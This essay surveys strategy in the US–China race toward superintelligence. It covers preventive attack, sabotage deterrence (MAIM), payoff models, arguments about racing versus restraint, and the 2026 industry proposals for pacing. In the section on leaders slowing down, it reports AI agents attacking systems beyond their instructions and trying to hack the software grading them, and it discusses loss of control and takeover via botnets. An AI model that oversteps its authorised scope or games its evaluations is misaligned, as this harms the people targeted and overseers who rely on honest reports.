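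Burdette and Demelash studied which conditions make preventive war more likely and applied them to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose and may have better weapons, while a state that fears a rival's future AGI has to act on a guess, probably from a weaker position. War may therefore be more likely just after one state builds AGI than before.

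China may also prefer not to attack. Mueller suggests it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results, and try to put them to better use. A country with a weak AI programme has less to gain from waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

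### Does racing defeat itself?

People who want the United States to race usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance, and that no sensible government could let a rival have it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, and Chinese leaders understand this, they have a strong reason to stop the American project before it succeeds. That reason grows stronger the more military advantage they expect the United States to gain. They might attack data centres and chip plants with hackers or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited.

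Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to the other dangers. An AI that can defeat every army is the most dangerous kind to lose control of, and the rapid progress that would make it so strong would also make it harder to control. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower the rest of the country and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

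The two authors accept that the United States could race without much risk of war if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it was likely to win. But the project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Spying makes things worse, because China could shrink the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

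This is a good argument against anyone who holds both beliefs, but it slightly overstates the risk of war. China might understand the danger and still hold back because it expected an attack to fail or to end in nuclear war. It might also not know when to attack. Katzke and Futerman say that the advantage is decisive only if AI improves in a sudden leap, and satellite pictures of a data centre don't show how close its models are to such a leap.

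They conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, like the coordination game in Abraham and colleagues' model. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but then there would be no dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. An agreement could therefore work even if each side could check on the other only imperfectly. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one half.

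*The Manhattan Trap* also describes how a government could convince itself to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will race. They would choose an agreement with China instead only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

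### If only one side believes it

The risk of war depends mainly on what the state that is behind believes. Suppose American leaders expect superintelligence to give them dominance and Chinese leaders don't. China then has little reason to attack, and the United States could race without much danger of war. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, because China wouldn't be racing either. Their reply assumes that the United States cares only about defence and judges China's beliefs correctly. But it might want dominance for its own sake, or want to finish before Chinese leaders change their minds.

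*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It also predicts that China will follow American progress closely, so Chinese leaders could change their minds. If they did so when the American project was nearly finished, they would have few options left other than a drastic attack. Whatever China believed, racing would still carry the risk of losing control of the AI.

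Suppose China believes AGI would give a decisive advantage and the United States doesn't. American companies would keep improving their models to please customers, and Chinese leaders would see this as a bid for world domination. The argument about war would still fully apply, even though the United States doesn't think it is racing. This case may be the more dangerous one, because a government that sees no race has no reason to reassure its rival or to expect an attack.

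A leading state therefore has a selfish reason to be careful about what it says. Mueller advises it not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival is nervous. He doubts the American government could do much to calm expectations, because AI companies have strong incentives to raise them to attract investment.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that rivals will want to disrupt each other's bids for superintelligence in any case, and that this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to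 sabotage the project.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project and might then secretly interfere with the training of its models. If this failed, it could launch open cyberattacks, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down before the state resorts to bombing.

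Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be stable because a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Each state therefore has a strong reason to stop the other's project, and little reason to start one that it expects the other to stop. They think the world is already approaching this condition. To make it safer, they want states to build data centres far from cities, allow some inspection, and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation.

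### Objections to MAIM

For MAIM to work, states have to know what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this threshold would come very late and be hard to see. A developer could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack, and almost any model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a much clearer trigger, a nuclear attack.

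Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company can automate its research gradually and in private. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. If it took only weeks, which Abecassis thinks is possible, a rival might find out too late.

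States also need to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because states would need the threat to get inspections but can't credibly threaten to punish what they can't see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies hardly need an excuse to spy on foreign AI projects. Spying would probably give each side a rough idea of the other's progress, but that is a poor basis for deciding to bomb another country.

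The next objection is that sabotage may not stop a large AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja think it can, because the biggest data centres are hard to put underground, most companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. In the role-playing exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but never stopped them.

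The prospect of delay may not deter a state if the prize is big enough. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 points to a state and trying to build it costs 10. If the state risks only the sabotage of its project, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage works at least 99 percent of the time. If the rival also does 1,000 points of other damage whenever it stops a project, a success rate of about 50 percent is enough to deter the attempt. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (hurting the country itself). Punishment deters better but is much more likely to lead to war.

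Mueller and Mazarr raised a similar problem in an earlier essay with their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman. They argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project gets sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state, but think it would still help, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing all inspections and warnings. They also hope rivals would single out the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, and so push developers towards safer ones.

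The last objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. A formula from Tan shows how MAD discourages a first strike. If a first strike has a probability $\pi$ of disarming the enemy, costs $I$ to carry out, and brings damage $D$ when it fails, it is worth launching only if the prize is more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $I = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$, a strike that works 80 percent of the time is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 262.5, and one that works 10 percent of the time only if the prize is at least 9,100. Submarines that can survive an attack keep $\pi$ low and so keep the peace. Under MAIM, by contrast, states have to be ready to strike first. Mazarr argues that this reverses the logic of MAD. Each side would study the other's AI programme with near paranoia, and might attack because of a mistake. A state close to building superintelligence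 would also have a reason to hurry, since superintelligence might let it prevent the attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI makes computer systems much more secure, a state could no longer stop a rival's project by hacking or secret sabotage, and only the threat of missiles would be left. MAIM would then lose the early steps of escalation that make it look fairly safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that MAIM, unlike MAD, relies on states disrupting a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and that it only has to hold for some years until states agree on something better. They are right that the temptation to sabotage exists anyway, and clear warnings are surely better than surprise attacks.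 But they haven't shown that announcing such threats would calm a rival. Iran is also much weaker than the United States and can't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, though the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. He also asks why, export controls aside, states weren't already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects if MAIM was the natural state of affairs. Perhaps their leaders didn't yet expect superintelligence, or they thought sabotage wouldn't work.

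### When both sides sabotage each other

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a less hopeful picture, in which the United States and China sabotage each other without preventing anything. His RAND paper models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which sabotage is the tempting choice, although the two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. The payoffs in this table are invented, but they have the same structure:

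| What the rival does | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 10 | 12 |
| Sabotages | 4 | 6 |

Each country gains 2 points by sabotaging the other, so both do it and get 6 points each instead of 10.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", sudden military breakthroughs that come with AGI, and finds that they make the situation less stable. In the example, suppose that a country that sabotages its rival without being sabotaged itself gets such a weapon, and that it gains 20 points while the rival loses 20. If the rival cooperates, sabotage now brings 32 points, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the rival sabotages, sabotage brings 6 points, compared with −16 for cooperating. In both cases, the gain from sabotage has risen from 2 points to 22.

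Repeated play also makes things worse. This is surprising because players who meet again can usually punish cheating and so learn to cooperate. The reason may be that advantages build up over time. A country that loses a year to sabotage starts the next round with weaker AI, and may eventually be too weak to punish anyone. The chance of a preemptive strike adds to the instability, since a country that waits may lose the means to respond.

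Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, or systems that don't do what their makers intend. Suppose every act of sabotage does 3 points of damage to each country, perhaps because the victim rushes to make up for lost time and skips safety tests. A country that would have gained 2 points from sabotage now loses 1, so both would rather cooperate. With wonder weapons, the shared damage would have to exceed 22 points for cooperation to be the better choice.

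### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr doubts that states will face the choice between attacking and submitting that MAIM describes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics may still need years to turn a discovery in biology into a medicine or a weapon. No state would then gain complete dominance in a single moment, and its rivals would have no obvious time to attack. He worries more about a series of separate disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

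He therefore proposes Resilient Equilibrium, a strategy that is nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against dangers both fear, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and would make its AI industry and society harder to damage. A country that can survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to panic when a rival makes a breakthrough.

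Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. If he is right about gradual progress, his plan is still safer than MAIM, because a false alarm doesn't oblige anybody to attack. The plan is less useful if AI research suddenly speeds up and one state pulls ahead, and he admits that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how leaders think. Staying level is also an awkward form of restraint, because China may not be able to tell whether the United States is trying to keep up or to win. When he wrote, around the beginning of 2026, most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat. As long as this is true, threats of sabotage would mostly address a fear that China doesn't have.

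### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller's chapter offers a more general way to compare these plans. A state can discourage an attack on its AI projects through denial, which makes the attack less likely to succeed; punishment, which makes it more harmful to the attacker; or reassurance, which makes it less attractive compared with peace.

A state that relies on denial might, for example, spread its computing over several sites, so that losing one data centre wouldn't stop its work. This doesn't threaten anybody, and Frelinger and Mueller include it in their wider strategy of resilience. But the state has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left exposed. Security also slows research, so the states that most want to be first may be the least willing to accept it. Denial works badly against attacks that cost almost nothing, because a hacker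 can keep trying even if the chance of success is tiny. Mueller notes that a state could also destroy its rival's means of attack first, though this might start the war it was trying to avoid.

Punishment can be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces. The United States could threaten to retaliate if China bombed its data centres. Threatening only China's data centres might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's. The threat has to be bigger than that, but the rival may not believe that the United States would, for example, start a nuclear war over one ruined training run. Announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation makes the threat more believable, but also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

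Secret sabotage is especially hard to punish. If a model's training fails, the company may not know whether the cause was a programming error, a disloyal employee or a foreign intelligence agency. Retaliating against the wrong country could start a war, and doing nothing could invite another attack. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. But Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could leave a state unaware of its own weakness, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win.

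Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing a project deters states whoever the saboteur is. This may be true when a state is deciding whether to start a project, but it doesn't help a government whose project has just failed and which has to decide whether to hit back, and against whom.

Reassurance means making peace look better to the rival. American and Chinese companies could develop some AI together, for example, or the United States could leave its data centres open to attack so that China wouldn't fear how they might be used. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government can nearly always find evidence for its suspicions. A state can also break its promises once it has what it wants. Leaving data centres exposed reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage, which might be difficult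 to ensure because American AI is so large and scattered. The private companies that own the data centres would also have to agree.

Most governments will want to combine these approaches, but some conflict. A state can't both protect its data centres from attack and leave them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals, and sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better at attacking. Mueller sees no such drawback to improving the ability to trace secret attacks. This makes threats of retaliation more believable, and it might also show that a failed training run was the company's own fault rather than sabotage.

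## Would winning sooner be the safer course?

Some people who worry about catastrophe want the United States to win the race because they think winning is the best protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be hard to control as well as powerful. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that developers may have to stop for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems are safe, or spend much of their computing power on safety research. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would keep racing for fear that its rival was about to overtake it.

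Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could also use its position to set rules for everyone. Once China saw that it would lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy, known as the entente, in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep important technology from its adversaries. It would become militarily superior and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to accept the offer than to compete.

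Aschenbrenner cites nuclear energy as a precedent, since the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for promises not to build bombs. But it didn't get the Soviet Union to accept any limits in the four years when it had the only atomic bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Americans negotiated with the Soviets, opened for signature only in 1968, when five countries had the bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give the United States far more leverage than a few early bombs did.

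### Would the leader spend its lead?

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far enough ahead chooses to be perfectly safe. But in the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even when it was winning. Aschenbrenner's plan gives the leader a reason to save its lead, because every month it spends on safety shortens the lead it needs to dictate terms to China. The leader also has to know that it is ahead. During the supposed missile gap, many Americans were sure they were behind when they weren't, and a government that believes it is behind is unlikely to slow down.

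A sprint may also leave the leader with less time for safety research. Suppose AGI is four years away for the United States and four and a half for China. If both countries double their speed, the United States gets there in two years and China in two and a quarter. The United States then has two fewer years for safety research, and its lead shrinks from six months to three. It keeps its six-month lead only if China speeds up by no more than 80 percent.

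The same problem exists among companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy makes competitors race to superintelligence as well as to better safety. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the faster race. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes.

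### What a six-month lead would buy

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, and the rival doesn't wait. At worst, each day of waiting takes a day off the lead. The table also includes a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

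| Wait for each new model | Lead after one wait | Lead after two waits | Lead after one wait if theft has already halved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 166 days | 152 days | 76 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The true cost is probably lower, because the company can keep working with its previous model while it waits. If the new model would make research $r$ times as fast, a wait of $W$ days costs only

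$$W\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

days of the lead. If the new model would make research a quarter faster, a 90-day wait costs 18 days, and the company could wait ten times before it lost its lead. If the new model would double the speed, each wait costs 45 days and the company could afford four. If it would quadruple the speed, each wait costs about 68 days and the company could afford two. Waiting therefore gets more expensive as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when checking matters most.

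Theft could be much worse than the table suggests. If hackers steal the new model ten days into a 90-day wait, they can use it 80 days before its makers do, because they don't have to obey the rule. Aschenbrenner sees a similar danger in any theft, since a thief who takes fewer precautions could get through an intelligence explosion faster than the owner. Brundage expects theft to keep other states close behind the United States by default. These states would mainly lack the computing power to adapt and run what they stole. A mandatory wait is therefore much safer if it comes with good security and limits on the rival's chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three bills to restrain China in other ways, and argues that the American lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. The arithmetic supports this claim for a few short waits, provided nobody steals the model.

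### If the rival gets there later

Being first doesn't end the danger from a rival's AI. Suppose the United States wins the race, and a year later China builds an AI that can disrupt the American system for controlling nuclear weapons in one attempt out of twenty. This would be alarming even if American AI could do the same to China nine times out of ten, because that advantage wouldn't remove China's ability to attack. China might also keep improving its AI until it overtook the United States, or lose control of it in the rush to catch up.

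To be safe, the winner would have to keep its rival from ever reaching certain capabilities and verify that the rival had stopped trying. This probably takes a much bigger lead than being first does, since a government that thinks its survival is at stake won't give up just because it is six months behind.

Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty with China fanciful because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. But a country could also secretly break the deal he wants to offer China after an American victory, so that deal would need verification too. He could answer that the United States would then be strong enough to survive some cheating, much as the Cold War powers could tolerate some cheating on arms control in the 1980s because each still had thousands of warheads. That difference is real only if the American lead is huge. If anyone finds a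 good way to check that a country isn't building superintelligence, the two governments could use it before the race is over, and might not need to finish the race.

### Would an authoritarian victory be a catastrophe?

Aschenbrenner also fears what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could turn against them. Robots could replace both and would always obey, while AI could watch every citizen and detect lies almost perfectly. Without coups or revolts, a dictatorship might last forever. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he doesn't base this argument on America having better ones. He wants a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. Amodei has similar fears. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing in January, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and as saying that China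 is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

A permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad as extinction, so this argument is a serious one. But an American victory wouldn't stop China's government from using AI against its own citizens, which it could do with AI a year behind the best. To prevent this, the United States would have to keep such AI out of China or interfere in how China is governed, and Aschenbrenner's deal promises not to interfere. An American victory is more likely to protect people outside China, though they need that protection only if a lead in AI lets a state dominate others. Winning also creates dangers at home. Amodei ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control huge data centres and could influence many millions of users.

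Opponents of the entente think it would start a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, because people will learn to build it before they learn to control it. Supporters agree that loss of control is possible, but expect that a leader with enough time would avoid it. A dictator can use AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys, so the more likely loss of control is, the less likely anyone is to end up with an obedient one.

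Suppose a sprint makes an American victory more likely but also makes everyone less careful. Whether sprinting is safer then depends heavily on the estimated size of each effect.

| | United States sprints | United States is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody loses control | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that China wins if nobody loses control | 20% | 40% |
| Overall chance that China wins and keeps control | 14% | 36% |

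The chance of either losing control or a Chinese victory is 44 percent with a sprint and 46 percent with caution. The sprint is slightly better if the two disasters are equally bad, but caution is better if losing control is more than 1.1 times as bad as a Chinese victory. If only half of Chinese victories would lead to lasting tyranny, the chance of tyranny is 7 percent with a sprint and 18 percent with caution, and the sprint makes sense only if tyranny is at least 1.8 times as bad as losing control. Someone who fears tyranny most could reasonably want to race, but only if they believe that racing greatly improves the chance of winning and doesn't add too much to the risk of losing control.

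Critics of the entente would rather let countries develop AI tools that people can control, and hold back AGI until its developers can show in numbers that it is safe, as aircraft makers must do for engines. They think China would do the same because its leaders don't want to lose control either. But a tool good enough at research could help somebody build AGI, so it would be hard to allow such tools while holding back AGI.

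### Would a faster race be a calmer one?

Sarah Kreps's case for speed doesn't require the United States to win. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, she starts from political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma. A state that arms itself for defence can frighten its rivals, who can't tell what the weapons are for, so they assume the worst and arm themselves too. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects the problem to be worse with AI, because nobody can count it as they can missiles, and because companies with their own timetables do most of the development. She therefore wants to get through this period of uncertainty quickly.

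If the yearly danger stays the same, a shorter period is safer. With a 2 percent chance each year that a misjudgement starts a war, the total chance is about 40 percent over 25 years and about 18 percent over ten. But racing may make each year more dangerous. If the yearly chance rose to 6 percent, the ten-year total would be about 46 percent, and the faster route would be worse. The two routes would be equally dangerous if the yearly chance on the faster one were just under 5 percent.

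Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. A government could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and how a rival might interpret them. She doesn't expect rivals to share one system, but if they built their own and agreed on common ways to test them, they might come to expect similar consequences from a given move. She acknowledges that such systems could repeat the same flawed assumptions, and that even rare errors could cause an escalation if governments trusted the systems too much. A good simulation might also make war more likely by convincing a leader that a surprise attack would succeed.

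Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got. She would improve their view by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. Brundage agrees that outsiders can estimate a country's computing power, but he points out that this leaves a lot unknown. The estimate doesn't show whether companies are using data centres in another country, what work the chips are doing or how much the algorithms get out of each chip, which are the things a worried government would most want to know.

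Speed also makes information outdated sooner. If the efficiency of a rival's software doubles every six months, a three-month-old report understates that efficiency by a factor of about 1.4. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the factor is eight. A fast race could therefore shorten the uncertain period but make the uncertainty worse. Kreps had a slower race in mind, with full AGI decades away. If Brundage's much shorter timeline is right, not much of the uncertain period is left to shorten.

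Her argument also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He wants American companies to lock down their research so China can't steal it, while she praises the Trump administration for supporting models that anyone can download and inspect. A company could partly satisfy both by publishing its test results and keeping its models and methods secret. But the more a state depends on its lead for safety, the less willing it will be to show a rival how to catch up.

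### When the leaders asked to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies began to ask for a slower race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Amodei feared that within a year a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

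This was a notable change for Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted the democracies to scale up quickly. But he still wants them to win. In November he rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Amodei's two aims are hard to reconcile without China's help. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it making AI safe. Suppose that an American company would otherwise reach such a level in two years and a Chinese one in two and a half. If the American company takes an extra year and the Chinese one doesn't, China gets there six months earlier. Amodei says that coordinated pacing needn't end the American lead. This could be true if chip controls slow China down too, or if Chinese companies depend on copying American models and so have less to copy.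 Otherwise the American lead is long enough for a few short waits but not for the extra year or two he thinks would help most.

Other companies supported the general idea. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Leaders of several companies spoke up again when Amodei published his more detailed plan at the end of November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was more sceptical when he spoke to Scientific American about an Anthropic proposal for a brake on AI. He thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk did respond favourably to the September essay, but it is easy to praise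 a slowdown that hasn't started.

Anthropic's own wait is better evidence, because a company at the front gave up some of its lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Still, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't think the company was giving up much.

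Critics suspected a commercial motive. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies wanted to block new competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

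The charge has some merit. Large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can, and if every company has to wait equally long for each new model, the leader stays ahead. But a wait that applied only to the strongest models would mostly burden the companies that are asking for it, and a proposal that helps its author may still make everyone safer. Karpf's question about who should set the pace is harder to answer, because the obvious alternative is the government, which wasn't eager to do it. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the November plan.

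According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI's leaders said that companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. The length of any wait would depend on the safeguards instead of being fixed in advance. Companies would need an agreed way to measure how smart a system is, which is hard because a model can nearly match its rivals on one test and fall far behind on another.

Even with a good measure, a limit could delay the leader long enough for it to lose its lead. A company that reached the limit would have to stop there until it could show that its safeguards worked. If this took six months, a rival that was six months behind would catch up, and if the rival hadn't agreed to the limit, it could keep going and take the lead.

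## What can one state do alone to lower the danger?

A state that slows down alone may lose its lead, but some precautions work whatever its rival does. It can protect its data centres, make sure hospitals and power grids can run without AI, and get better at countering new weapons. The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose consists largely of precautions like these.

One argument against an all-out race is that many things have to go right for it to pay off. According to *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, the RAND paper identifies five assumptions behind the plan to sprint. They are that the United States reaches AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, all five would hold only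 about a third of the time. But the assumptions aren't independent. For example, an AGI that brings quick benefits is more likely to bring a lasting advantage, but it also gives rivals more reason to attack.

### Riding out an attack

In the early 1950s, the United States relied on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack could have destroyed many of those bombers on the ground. Soviet bombers had the same weakness. A government that thought war was imminent therefore had a reason to strike first, since it might have little left to strike with the next day. Later both countries put missiles in submarines and concrete silos. Nuclear planners say a force can "ride out" an attack if enough of it survives to retaliate. A leader with such a force can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

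Frelinger and Mueller want to make the race to AGI more stable in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because a submarine that survives an attack can destroy the attacker's cities, while a data centre that survives can only keep working. Protecting AI mostly makes an attack less useful, so the threat of retaliation still has to come from elsewhere. Mazarr, whose own plan also relies on resilience, wants the United States to keep so many ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

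The first part of AGI Rideout is a resilient AI ecosystem, which includes data centres and the electricity, chips, software and people they depend on. Companies can spread their computing over more sites, keep spare equipment and guard their most important researchers. Mazarr would also hide some facilities and have the country practise operating with damaged systems. Protection against hackers is becoming more urgent. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyberattacks have not had strategic effects mainly because human experts are scarce, and that AI will ease this shortage.

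The second part is the ability to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Countries were countering new weapons quickly long before AI. In the autumn of 1939, German magnetic mines sank many ships around Britain. That November the British recovered one intact from the Thames estuary and worked out how it detected ships. They then fitted ships with electric cables that cancelled the hulls' magnetic fields. The mines remained dangerous, but they didn't close Britain's ports.

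A country facing AI-enabled weapons might use large numbers of cheap drones, which are hard to destroy in one blow, or decoys that mislead the enemy's software. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and other RAND researchers recommend both mass and deception, along with cyber resilience and mission command, which lets junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders so that they can keep fighting if they lose contact with headquarters. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, predicts that a force that can adapt overnight will crush one that takes years to buy new equipment.

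### How the two parts could prevent a war

The state in the earlier example would lose 100 points if its rival came to dominate it. It would lose 30 points by attacking the rival's AI programme, but the attack would remove two-thirds of the danger. It therefore attacks if it believes the chance of domination without an attack is above 45 percent.

Suppose the rival has protected its data centres, and an attack would remove only a third of the danger. The state then attacks only if it puts the chance above 90 percent. Countermeasures can have the same effect. If the state could blunt the rival's new weapons, so that it would lose 50 points instead of 100 by falling behind, its threshold would also be 90 percent.

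| | Falling behind costs 100 | Falling behind costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack removes two-thirds of the danger | Attacks above 45% | Attacks above 90% |
| An attack removes one-third of the danger | Attacks above 90% | Never attacks |

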